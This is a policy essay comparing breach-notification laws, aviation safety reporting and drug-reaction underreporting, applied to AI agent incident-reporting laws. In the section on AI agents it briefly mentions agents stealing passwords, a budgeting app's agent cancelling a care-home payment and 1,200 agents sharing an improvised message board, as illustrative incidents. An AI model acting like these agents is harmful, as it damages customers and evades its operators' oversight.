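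Vaaler and Greenwood found that neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed fell significantly after a state adopted a notification law. They compared states from 2005 to 2019, using a database of more than 9,000 breaches kept by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The result was the same for hacks and employees' mistakes, for companies outside the S&P 500 index of the largest listed firms, and for laws that let victims sue.

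The researchers knew that the laws could distort the count of breaches, because the Clearinghouse gathers some of its cases from notices that states publish. Their model removes changes that affected the whole country in a given year, but it does not correct for a jump in known breaches in one state after that state's own law. More usefully, they repeated the analysis using only health care breaches, which came largely from a federal source, and again without the breaches that came from attorneys general. They still found no fall in breaches. These two checks address official notices, but not press reports, which the Clearinghouse also collects and which can result from a customer showing a notification letter to a journalist.

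Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates are too imprecise to show that the true effect is close to zero, although they call their results "precisely estimated nulls". Their main estimate is 4% fewer breaches, but its standard error implies a range from about 24% fewer to 21% more. For laws that require a report to the attorney general, the range is wider, from 25% fewer to 39% more. Their test for a negligible effect is also so generous that an 80% fall in the number of records exposed would count as negligible.

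*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024), published in *MIS Quarterly*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same general method. It followed individual companies rather than state totals and found significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. Breaches fell more at companies that relied more on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

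The studies may disagree partly because some measure companies and others measure states. A state total mixes companies that have a strong reason to respond to a change in the law with companies that have almost none. The Clearinghouse may also assign all the records from a national breach to the company's home state, even when most customers live elsewhere. Both problems make a real effect harder to see in state data.

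Publicity is a smaller problem for a study that finds a fall in breaches, because if notices made more breaches known, the true fall was larger than the measured one. But companies that feared disclosure might have investigated less, which would have reduced the number of known breaches without improving security. The new executives and repaired controls make that explanation less likely, because a company that wanted to avoid discovering breaches would have had little reason for either.

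### What companies did about security

Murciano-Goroff avoided the counting problem by measuring the age of companies' web server software, which outsiders can usually see whether or not the companies disclose breaches. When someone visits a website, the server usually sends back the name and version of its software. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, also saves this information. Old versions tend to have known security holes, so the software's age gives some idea of how carefully a company maintains its systems.

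The full dataset covers 213,810 companies, but the estimate for California's law uses only about 14,000 to 15,000 websites from 2000 to 2005. All ran Apache, a free server program that did not update itself, so somebody had to decide to install each new version. The sites belonged to businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, shops and clinics. The law was unlikely to affect a florist in Georgia, for example, because it probably had no Californian customers.

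After the law, Californian companies used software that was 10 to 15 days newer than it would otherwise have been, an improvement of 1.7% to 2.7% (the paper's abstract gives 1.8% to 2.8%). The range allows for companies that hid their version number, which may have been unusually careful or about average. Murciano-Goroff found no significant effect among companies that used Microsoft's server software, though those servers revealed only major versions, not routine security updates.

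The paper also reports an effect several times larger at companies with more than 250 employees, but its figures are inconsistent. In the same sample, software became 0.49 months newer at the smaller companies and 1.53 months newer at the larger ones, yet only 0.33 months newer overall. The overall effect should lie between the other two, so the result for large companies is unreliable.

A gain of two weeks would be hard to detect in breach counts. Murciano-Goroff found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicly known hack. For a busy health care website in 2017, the predicted yearly risk was about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software. Even if old software caused the whole difference, the same model implies that making software 2.7% newer would lower the odds of a hack by less than half a per cent. Companies may have made larger improvements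 that a server's version number would not show, such as encrypting data.

One reason for such a weak response may be that customers rarely punish companies for breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studies Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had stolen customers' card details from its tills. The company later put the number at 56 million.

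Every Home Depot store suffered the same bad publicity, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected stores for comparison. Instead, they compared the 188 stores in their data that had a Lowe's, the main rival, within three miles with the 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have dropped more where they could easily shop at Lowe's. Over 20 weeks, about ten of them after the news broke, the researchers found no such difference in sales or in the number of visits.

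The study rules out a large loss of customers but not a moderate one. Its standard errors are compatible with anything from about 5% fewer visits to 7% more, and the range for sales is wider. It covers only debit card payments through one bank. It would also miss any loss that was equally large at both groups of stores, for example if customers put off buying a new kitchen. In another study that Hydari and colleagues cite, customers of a retailer with several sales channels spent less in the channel that hackers had breached, but many moved to the retailer's other channels and the effect faded.

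Home Depot's announcement that September warned of liabilities, litigation and repair costs but did not mention lost sales, which suggests the company worried more about lawsuits than about losing customers. Estimates of what a 2013 breach cost the retailer Target range from $248 million to $2.2 billion, according to Vaaler and Greenwood. But a substantial share of that went to banks and card companies, which would probably have found out about the breach without a notification law.

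### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. The table also shows how a disclosure law could distort each measure.

| Study | Measure | Result | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft complaints, 2002–2009 | 6.1% lower | Letters prompt complaints |
| Kesari | Identity theft complaints, 2000–2020 | 5.6% lower for basic notice | Letters prompt complaints |
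| Vaaler and Greenwood | Known breaches by state, 2005–2019 | No significant change | Notices make more breaches known |
| *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* | Breaches by company | Fewer | Notices make more breaches known, or companies look less |
| Murciano-Goroff | Age of server software, 2000–2005 | 1.7–2.7% newer | Little, since outsiders can read the version |
| Hydari and colleagues | Sales at Home Depot, 2014 | No measurable loss | Little, since every store had the same publicity |

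Most of these results are compatible. Identity theft can fall while the number of breaches stays the same, if people who receive a breach notification letter protect themselves. This also fits the tiny change in server software and the shoppers who kept going to Home Depot. The only direct conflict is between the two studies that counted breaches, and the state study's confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of one fifth.

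### Duties to tell investors and governments

Newer rules require companies to report to other audiences. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, adopted its disclosure rule for material cybersecurity incidents in July 2023. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports to the federal government within 72 hours of discovery. Kesari describes it as mainly a national security law and contrasts it with state laws that protect consumers and often allow 45 to 90 days for notification.

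The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, set a lower threshold for notifying the regulator of a breach than for notifying the people affected. A company had 72 hours to tell the regulator unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it had to tell the people affected only if the risk to them was high. The regulator therefore heard about many breaches that the public did not.

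These rules are harder to evaluate than the state laws because each covers a whole country or the entire EU, so researchers cannot compare early adopters with late ones, as they can with Colorado and New Mexico. Most evidence about investors comes from studies of share prices. Kesari reports that Goel and Shawky found that prices dip after a company announces a breach and soon recover, which suggests that investors are not much harsher than shoppers. Mitts and Talley found signs of insider trading before the announcement. A delay between discovery and disclosure can therefore let people who know about the breach profit before customers are notified.

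### Applying the results to AI agents

The evidence on reporting to regulators only partly supports the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require confidential reports to officials but no notice to the people affected. The breach laws associated with a 9.6% fall in identity theft required both reports to regulators and notice to customers. These studies cannot show how much of the fall would have occurred without the notice to customers.

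Disclosure helps people most when they still have time to act. Thieves may use a stolen identity months or years after the breach, so a letter that arrives after six weeks can still prevent harm. There is a similar delay when an agent steals passwords, and Services Australia could have used an early warning to check its systems. The budgeting app's agent does harm as soon as it cancels the payment to the care home, so a letter can help the customer restore the payment but can't prevent the cancellation. The breach studies are therefore a better guide to agents that steal data than to agents that take wrong actions.

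Kesari's finding on low-risk breaches is a reason for caution about notifying the public of every near miss. Suppose the app company wrote to its customers each time a safeguard stopped the agent from touching a large payment. After twenty such letters, few people would open the one about the care home. A regulator, however, might learn from the same twenty events that the company was relying too heavily on the safeguard. The finding concerns notices to consumers, so it is not evidence against collecting near-miss reports confidentially.

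Disclosure rules for agents may also be able to borrow the part of the exemption that seems to help. A company could avoid notifying its customers about an agent incident if it had examined the logs, recorded why nobody was at risk and sent that record to the regulator. A company that had kept no logs, or had not read them, would have to notify everyone. This rule would give companies a reason to look for incidents, which most reporting duties discourage.

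## Changes in immunity and confidentiality in aviation reporting

Breach notification laws use the threat of publicity to make companies take more care. Aviation regulators have more often promised secrecy and leniency, because the pilot who misheard an instruction may be the only person who knows about the mistake. Since the 1950s they have strengthened and weakened those promises several times, and reporting seems to have risen and fallen with them. In Denmark and the Netherlands it reportedly halved after people found that reporting was riskier than they had thought. But the evidence is before-and-after counts without control groups, and some of the counts are missing.

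### How the American system handles a report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs above her assigned altitude, and reports this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Two analysts read her report within five working days, according to NASA, and may phone her for details. They then remove everything that could identify her, return the strip of the form that shows her name and the date, and destroy the original. She keeps the strip as proof that she filed. About 7% of de-identified reports go into a public database, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the system's former director Linda Connell.

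The pilot gets two separate protections. The first is confidentiality: NASA does not tell the FAA, the aviation regulator, who reported, and a regulation bars the FAA from using the report to discipline her. But the FAA may hear about the climb anyway, for example from a controller. The second protection covers that case. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

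- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver makes a report work like insurance. Reporting has almost no downside for the pilot, but if she stays silent and somebody else noticed the climb, she could face the full penalty. The words "should have known" also stop her from postponing the deadline by not checking. California's AI law does not clearly prevent this kind of delay.

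Neither immunity nor confidentiality covers crimes or accidents. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The reporter's name stays on these reports, and the FAA gets a copy. Filing with NASA does not replace any other required report.

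ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports a total of more than 2.3 million since 1976 and a monthly intake that generally exceeds 10,000. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from pilots of airliners and air taxis and 266, or 3%, from controllers. In the late 1970s, controllers sent 44.5% of reports. The FAA's own voluntary programmes may explain much of the decline in controllers' share.

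Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, urged pilots to send supportive comments to a federal review before 7 July 2025. The alarm seems to have been unnecessary. AOPA, the pilots' association, had heard that the review was routine, and federal law requires one at least every three years for most programmes that collect data. NASA raised the spending limit on the contract for running the system in February 2026, according to its *ASRS and Related Reporting Systems* (2026), and the system's newsletter was still appearing in June. Dyer also wrongly states that a pilot can use the immunity only once every five years. Pilots can file as often as they like, and lose the immunity only if the FAA has found a violation. Funding is a more persistent problem. Connell said the budget had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports kept breaking records.

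### Who receives the report

American officials tried three other arrangements before they settled on NASA, and they narrowed the immunity three years later.

| Period | Recipient | Who escaped penalties | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–59 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Nobody, if the board learned of the violation another way | Unknown |
| 1968–71 | FAA | Everyone involved | Unknown |
| 1975–76 | FAA | The person who reported | None in six months, or about a tenth of NASA's number |
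| 1976–79 | NASA | Everyone involved | 1,464 in the first three months, later over 5,000 a year |
| Since 1979 | NASA | The person who reported | 106,087 in 2023 |

The first programme dealt with near midair collisions. Some airlines had already invited anonymous reports, but these efforts failed because pilots feared federal discipline, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, promised to keep names secret and not to use the reports against anyone. It could still punish a pilot if it learned of the violation from another source. FAA's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959) ended the programme on the ground that more reports would only repeat what the board already knew.

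By 1968 the FAA had concluded that fear of enforcement was still discouraging reports. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) gave immunity to everyone involved in a reported near collision, even if an investigation later revealed a violation. The FAA also introduced a new postage-free form, and controllers stopped asking pilots whether they intended to file an official report. Any change in the number of reports could therefore have had several causes.

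Eisenbraun writes that reports "fell dramatically" after the FAA withdrew this immunity, and that the FAA then abandoned the programme. This would be strong evidence if he gave figures, but he gives none. He also dates the withdrawal to about a year after the programme began, whereas FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971. FAA's *Near midair collision report of 1968* (1969) covers only the first year, so it does not show what happened later. Eisenbraun took the story from congressional testimony in 1979 by people who were trying to save a later immunity. Reports may well have fallen, but we don't know by how much.

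A crash in December 1974 revived the idea. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, and Connell says it also told the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information.

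The FAA opened a general reporting programme in May 1975. Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), which quotes the agency's chronology, shows that the programme offered immunity from the start, with exceptions for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to Connell, it received no reports in six months. Many people in aviation believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data in its earlier study of near collisions, and the airline pilots' union told the agency that somebody else had to receive the reports.

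NASA took over in April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, its first quarterly summary, records 1,464 reports in three months. Eisenbraun describes the change as a roughly tenfold increase, which implies that the FAA had been receiving about 150 reports a quarter. That cannot be right if the FAA had received none, but the increase was very large either way.

The handover of reporting from the FAA to NASA is the most useful American comparison, because the FAA offered immunity both before and after it. The offer of leniency evidently did little to encourage reporting while the agency that could punish pilots also received their reports. But other things changed at the same time. The new waiver covered everyone involved in an incident, not only the person who reported it, and NASA agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of its database. Pilots' and controllers' organisations,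 most of which had opposed the FAA's programme, now recommended NASA's to their members. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* attributes much of the system's success to their involvement in its design. Their endorsement might have produced a large part of the increase even if reports had still gone to the FAA.

### Does immunity protect wrongdoers?

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed keeping the reports anonymous but ending the immunity. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA would lose little if the system collapsed,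 because it already knew about most of the problems the reports described.

John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed how many cases immunity had blocked. He found that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. Another 40% involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. If those shares apply to the 116 cases, immunity alone blocked about 37 in two years.

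Defenders of the system also argued that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement. That figure may understate how many reports involved violations, because it seems to count only those that matched an FAA investigation, 175 out of some 5,500 a year. Many others may have described violations that the FAA had never heard of. Connell later estimated that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with an infraction, so more than half may have involved one. But the FAA could not have punished violations it did not know about, so it lost no enforcement cases by granting immunity for them, and it gained the information.

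The better reply to Bond is that the worst conduct never qualified for immunity. A pilot who crashed, smuggled drugs or deliberately broke a rule could not escape a penalty by reporting it to NASA, and the safety board investigated accidents whether or not anyone filed a report. European controllers who sought protection in the 2000s accepted a similar limit. An editorial in the trade magazine Flight International noted that nobody was asking for protection from gross negligence.

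Reports filed for self-protection can be less accurate. The FAA warns that people who have broken a rule may play down their own blame, and nobody verifies a report unless it leads to a safety alert. An AI developer reporting under a safe harbour would have the same temptation. If it had to hand over its agent's logs, they would provide a check that a pilot's memory does not.

Bond settled for a compromise in 1979. Anonymity became part of the federal regulations, but the waiver now covered only the person who filed the report, and only if they had no earlier violation. The FAA could also continue an investigation to a formal finding. It had previously stopped investigating as soon as it learned that a report existed, which frustrated its inspectors.

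This was a real reduction in immunity, so it ought to show whether immunity affects reporting, but Eisenbraun, writing soon afterwards, has no counts from after the change. He expected the total not to fall, because the captain and first officer now each had to file to be protected, whereas one report had previously protected everybody in the cockpit. Weaker protection could therefore produce more reports about the same number of events. NASA merges reports of the same event into one database record, but its yearly totals count each report. Some reports also now reach NASA as data transfers from other safety programmes. The growth from about 5,000 reports a year to more than 100,000 is therefore poor evidence of a proportional increase in pilots' candour.

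### Denmark: publication, then a duty to report

Denmark's aviation authority used to collect reports without any legal protection for those who wrote them. In 1997 the freedom of information act forced it to reveal what the reports contained. Christensen (2007), who was a director at the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that aircraft operators criticized it and the country's accident investigators stopped giving it supplementary information. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996.

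The authority began discussing a new system with the transport ministry that year. In 2001 parliament unanimously made it illegal to fail to report a safety occurrence, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and barred prosecutors from using a report to the authority against the person who had filed it. The law in effect created a compulsory near-miss scheme. It applied to irregular events that had affected flight safety, or might have done, but did not amount to an accident or an official "incident".

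ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the United Nations' aviation agency, gives results for the first two years. Reports of events during flight operations rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002:

| Type of report | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
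| Flight operations | 69% | 2,500 |
| Air traffic control | 24% | 870 |
| Technical | 6% | 220 |
| Airports | 1% | 40 |

The air traffic reports included many events of a type that nobody had reported before. The increase also lasted. Christensen counts 20,722 reports by late March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year. Monthly totals ranged from 205 in December 2001 to 444 in September 2003.

The 75% figure may overstate the law's effect, though. The paper does not give the earlier number or the years it compares. If reporting had stayed at its 1998 level until the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought it back to only about 88% of the 1996 level. Much of the improvement could therefore have been a recovery from the damage done in 1997. A recovery would not as easily explain the new air traffic reports.

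The three parts of the 2001 law took effect together and came with new forms, so the results do not show which part worked. Denmark's paper credits the combination. The fall in reporting after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality alone, because the main change was that outsiders could read the reports. But Christensen compares only two single years and does not give the number of flights in either.

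The authority kept reports secret but still published lessons from them. It released anonymised statistics every year, and from 2004 it added analysis and an account of its own response. In June 2003 the European Union adopted a directive with the same three features, the forerunner of its current rule on aviation reporting.

### The Netherlands: prosecution without punishment

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Prosecutors later charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, a journalist at Flight International, reports that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. "We are still suffering because of it," said Eric Kroese, head of the Dutch air traffic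 control organisation.

If the prosecution caused the fall in reporting, the fear of a trial was enough to silence people even though nobody went to prison. It would also mean that a safety regulator cannot promise reporters much protection by itself. The FAA can waive its own fines, but it has no power over a public prosecutor, which is why Denmark needed an act of parliament.

The Dutch figure comes from the controllers' employer, which wanted legal protection for them. Neither Moxon nor the magazine's editorial gives the number of reports or the period over which they halved. According to the editorial, Erik Merckx of Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, said that no such fall had appeared across Europe. A general decline in reporting is therefore a less likely explanation, although Eurocontrol's central system was new and may have missed one.

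The Danish and Dutch cases support each other because different events, publication in one and prosecution in the other, led to a similar fall in reporting. However, both accounts come from officials who favoured stronger protection, and officials in a country where reporting held up after a prosecution would have had less reason to mention it.

### More reports and safer flights

None of these counts shows that protecting reporters prevented accidents, because a rise in reports may reflect more candour, more flying or more danger.

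AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* illustrates the problem. In 2023, NASA welcomed an expected 52% increase in reports over 2020. But the pandemic had reduced flying in 2020 and cut the number of reports from 107,879 to 65,656. The 2023 total was still slightly below the 2019 total.

A rise in recorded incidents can partly reflect better detection and recording. When recorded cases of aircraft flying too close together doubled in 2012, the FAA's air traffic chief attributed this to the agency finding problems it might previously have missed (Aviation Today, 2013). *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress (Moore, 1987), shows that reports of near midair collisions rose every year from 1982, partly because the FAA had previously failed to record many of them. Yet there were 24 midair collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years, and the FAA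 found no statistical correlation between reported near collisions and actual ones.

Denmark has somewhat better evidence of a benefit. The new reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft, vehicle or person might have ended up on a runway by mistake, and the authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives the number of these runway incursions in Danish private aviation:

| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
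|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The number more than doubled in the first full year after the campaign began, probably in part because the campaign reminded people to report. It then fell by 83% in three years. Total reporting stayed roughly level over the whole period, which makes it less likely that people had stopped writing to the authority. But the figures are not adjusted for changes in traffic, and most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, where something else could have changed.

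Individual cases show how a report can prevent an accident. In the 1970s a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night descended to 3,500 feet with a controller's permission, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report to reach NASA, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. Neither pilot had crashed, so no accident investigator would have examined the procedure. Such successes were local at first. In a 1979 evaluation, the reporting system's advisory committee praised its usefulness but conceded that it had not yet significantly changed the organisations that ran American aviation.

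### Protecting people and protecting companies

ASRS and the Danish law protect individuals, whereas the AI laws require companies to report. Pilots usually worry most about their licences, and because the FAA can suspend a licence, it can also promise not to. An AI regulator has no such control over the lawsuits and lost customers that companies fear.

The engineer who wrote the budgeting app's faulty payment check fears losing her job, and a waiver of government penalties would not protect her from that. Only confidentiality would help, but NASA's method of deleting names from reports would work less well for her than for pilots. A report about a missed altitude could have come from any of thousands of American pilots, but if the app company has only two engineers, deleting her name will not hide her from her manager.

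Reports from a large AI developer are just as difficult to de-identify, since very few companies could have written a report about 1,200 agents sharing an improvised message board. NASA faced a milder conflict between secrecy and useful detail, and left aircraft models out of its database until 1995. The equivalent detail for an AI agent is the model's name and version.

Of these cases, Denmark in 1997 is probably the most similar to an AI company's situation, because operators as well as individuals objected when the reports became public. This suggests that organisations may also share less when they expect publication. But an airline could not stop its pilots from telling the authorities about an in-flight event, whereas an AI developer is often the only witness to an incident.

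The American system allows confidential and mandatory reporting at once, because a pilot's letter to NASA does not replace any mandatory report. AI proposals that borrow from ASRS could likewise give employees a confidential channel while keeping the company's own legal duty to report. The engineer could then describe the faulty check to a body with no power to punish anyone, even if her company's lawyers had decided that the cancelled payments fell below the reporting threshold.

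## Comparing reports with independent counts

The aviation counts cannot show how many events pilots did not report. Estimating that number requires a count that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. Researchers can find events through hospital records, surveys of the people involved, sensors, or a second database, then check how many of those events also appear in the reporting system.

Suppose a nurse reads every patient record on a ward and finds 50 serious drug reactions, but the regulator has received reports of only three of them, so 94% went unreported. The true rate of underreporting may be higher, because doctors don't write everything down and the nurse will have missed some reactions, or lower, if she blamed a drug for symptoms caused by the illness.

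Medicine has the most studies comparing reports with independent counts, and they typically find that more than nine in ten adverse drug reactions go unreported. The known gaps for data breaches and aviation near misses are smaller but still large. Nobody appears to have published an independent count of AI agent incidents.

### From the bedside to the regulator

In Europe, a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine caused harm can tell either the manufacturer or the national regulator. The report then goes to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database (Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 2022).

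In some countries, drug manufacturers file most reports of adverse reactions. In Canada they filed 96.1% of reports of serious reactions in 2019, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program*. But a manufacturer usually has to hear about a reaction from a clinician or patient, so a strict reporting duty on manufacturers can't make up for clinicians and patients who don't tell them. An AI developer similarly depends on others to tell it about incidents when its model runs inside another company's product.

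Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) provides the standard estimate of underreporting. It collects 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Each report represents five or six reactions at the low end of that range and 50 at the high end, so a regulator can't correct its totals by multiplying them by a standard factor.

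Some studies found that serious reactions were reported somewhat more often. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, 95% of the more serious reactions went unreported. Another 19 studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and the median share unreported was 85%.

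Even for severe reactions, reporting rates vary widely from place to place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. Staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients.

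The studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed are now at least 20 years old, and regulators have since made reporting easier for patients. Researchers still cite the 94% figure, and no later review seems to have replaced it.

### Does a legal duty on clinicians help?

Swiss law requires clinicians to report serious or previously unknown drug reactions. Yet *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026) cites an eight-year study in which the regulator received reports of only 5% of hospital admissions for drug reactions. The rate was 12% for admissions in which the patient died in hospital.

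Finland would make a good comparison with its Nordic neighbours, because reporting is voluntary for all Finnish clinicians while the neighbours impose at least some reporting duties. Studies in those neighbours found that 75% to 99% of reactions went unreported, but nobody has measured the Finnish rate in the same way.

Whether a country requires clinicians to report may not matter much if they don't know the rule. Sandberg and colleagues analysed answers from 132 Finnish clinicians, of whom 40% wrongly believed they had to report and only 17% knew they didn't. In Switzerland, about 65% of the 1,108 doctors and pharmacists in Strobel and colleagues' survey had learned of their duty in training. Both samples were volunteers, who probably know more about reporting than their colleagues.

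Canada offers a better test because it changed its law to require hospitals to report serious drug reactions from December 2019. Health Canada received 850 such reports from hospitals in 2019 and 4,970 in 2020, almost six times as many. The number of reactions can't plausibly have risen that much in a year. This counts against an older claim in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Drug Safety and Health Canada* that mandatory reporting does not seem to improve reporting rates.

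The increase varied widely between hospitals, though. Between 2020 and 2022, Vancouver General Hospital filed 1,149 reports and five hospitals in the CHU de Québec group filed 1,713, together about a fifth of the national total. The four hospitals of Toronto's University Health Network filed 38 combined. By 2022 the annual national total had fallen to 3,884, although Health Canada had held webinars and contacted hospitals hundreds of times to explain the duty. The pandemic began a few months after the law took effect and may have reduced reporting.

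Elsewhere in Quebec City, researchers read the records of 500 patients at a heart and lung hospital, half from before the law and half from after. They found 302 serious adverse events, including 162 in 2020 and 2021, and no sign that staff had reported any of them. The researchers counted an event as reported only if the patient's record contained proof, such as a form or a note, so they could have missed some reports. But a count of zero seems unlikely if the hospital was following the law.

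The available rates don't show a clear advantage for mandatory reporting:

| Place | Legal duty | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Yes | 5% of admissions for drug reactions |
| Finland's Nordic neighbours | At least in part | 1–25% |
| Canada, before the hospital duty | No | 4% of toxic epidermal necrolysis episodes |
| One Quebec hospital, 2020–21 | Yes | 0 of 162 serious events |

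These studies counted different things, so the table can't be used to rank the countries. It shows, however, that reporting can stay very low under a legal duty. The Canadian duty seems to have worked where a hospital organised itself to comply.

The wording of the duty may be part of the problem. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) require hospitals to provide information "that is in their control", which doesn't clearly oblige anyone to look for reactions that staff haven't recognised. The American state laws on AI have the same weakness.

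More reports have not clearly led to more lessons either. Health Canada makes an average of 15 safety recommendations a year, such as changes to a drug's label, and hospital reports were the main trigger for 0.5% of them. These figures probably include years before the reporting duty, so they may understate what the newer reports contribute.

### Looking for reactions in hospital codes

A small research team in Switzerland increased reporting far more than the legal duty had (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026, *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*). The team used the diagnosis codes that hospitals already assign to every patient after discharge, some of which indicate that a drug caused the illness.

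The researchers applied this filter to about 23,500 admissions at four hospitals in the second half of 2023. They read 814 of the records it picked out, confirmed 200 admissions for drug reactions, and reported all 200 to the regulator. The same hospitals had previously averaged 18 reports a year. Checking a record took a median of one minute, and compiling and sending a report took eight minutes, so the work took roughly 40 hours in total.

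Weber and colleagues estimate that the four hospitals have about 500 such admissions a year. If so, the hospitals' usual 18 reports covered less than 4% of them, and even that figure is too high because the 18 included reactions that hadn't led to an admission. The estimate of 500 is probably too low, since the filter can't find a reaction that nobody coded.

The law was the same before and during the study, but during the study somebody searched the records. This suggests that failure to notice or recognise reactions, or to find time for the form, explains more of the gap than deliberate concealment. But more reports aren't necessarily more informative. Of the 200 admissions, 56 were for acute poisonings, many with sedatives, painkillers and other drugs whose dangers regulators already know well.

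### Data breaches below the surface

Companies have stronger reasons than nurses to keep quiet. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) divides data breaches into four layers: those the company never detects, those it detects but tells nobody about, those it discloses to customers or officials without the public finding out, and those the public knows about. Only the last layer appears in public databases.

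Public counts of data breaches seem to miss many cases. In 2014, California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont published the breach notification letters they received. These four states had only 14% of American companies, but their letters accounted for about 40% of the breaches in a national list kept by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit. The list would presumably have been much longer if other states had published their letters too.

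However, the comparison exaggerates the gap. Notification depends on where the customers live, so the letters came from many companies outside the four states, which makes 14% too small a base for the comparison.

Bisogni and colleagues base their main estimate on differences between state laws. They took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 and assumed that companies in the same industry suffer breaches at the same rate in every state. If so, when a state has fewer known breaches per company, more breaches must stay hidden there because of its law. The table shows each provision's estimated effect on the number of publicly known breaches.

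| Provision | Change in known breaches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general publishes the notices | +43% | +7% to +93% |
| Attorney general receives notices but doesn't publish them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
| Companies must tell credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Low-risk breaches are exempt | −21% | −35% to −3% |
| Law caps the penalty for not notifying | −5% | −20% to +12% |
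| Customers can sue over a failure to notify | +13% | −6% to +35% |

Neither penalty provision had a significant effect. Bisogni and colleagues infer that companies worry more about their reputation than about the legal consequences of not disclosing. This is plausible, but every state had some penalty, so the study compares capped penalties with uncapped ones. It can't show what would happen without penalties.

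The results also depend on which industries the model includes. Many banks and retailers operate in several states, so the researchers ran the model again without finance and general business. Only the credit-agency result held up well. The effect of the exemption for low-risk breaches disappeared, moving from 21% fewer known breaches to 2% more, so the paper is wrong to describe the direction of its results as unchanged. The effect of publication fell to 28% and was no longer statistically significant.

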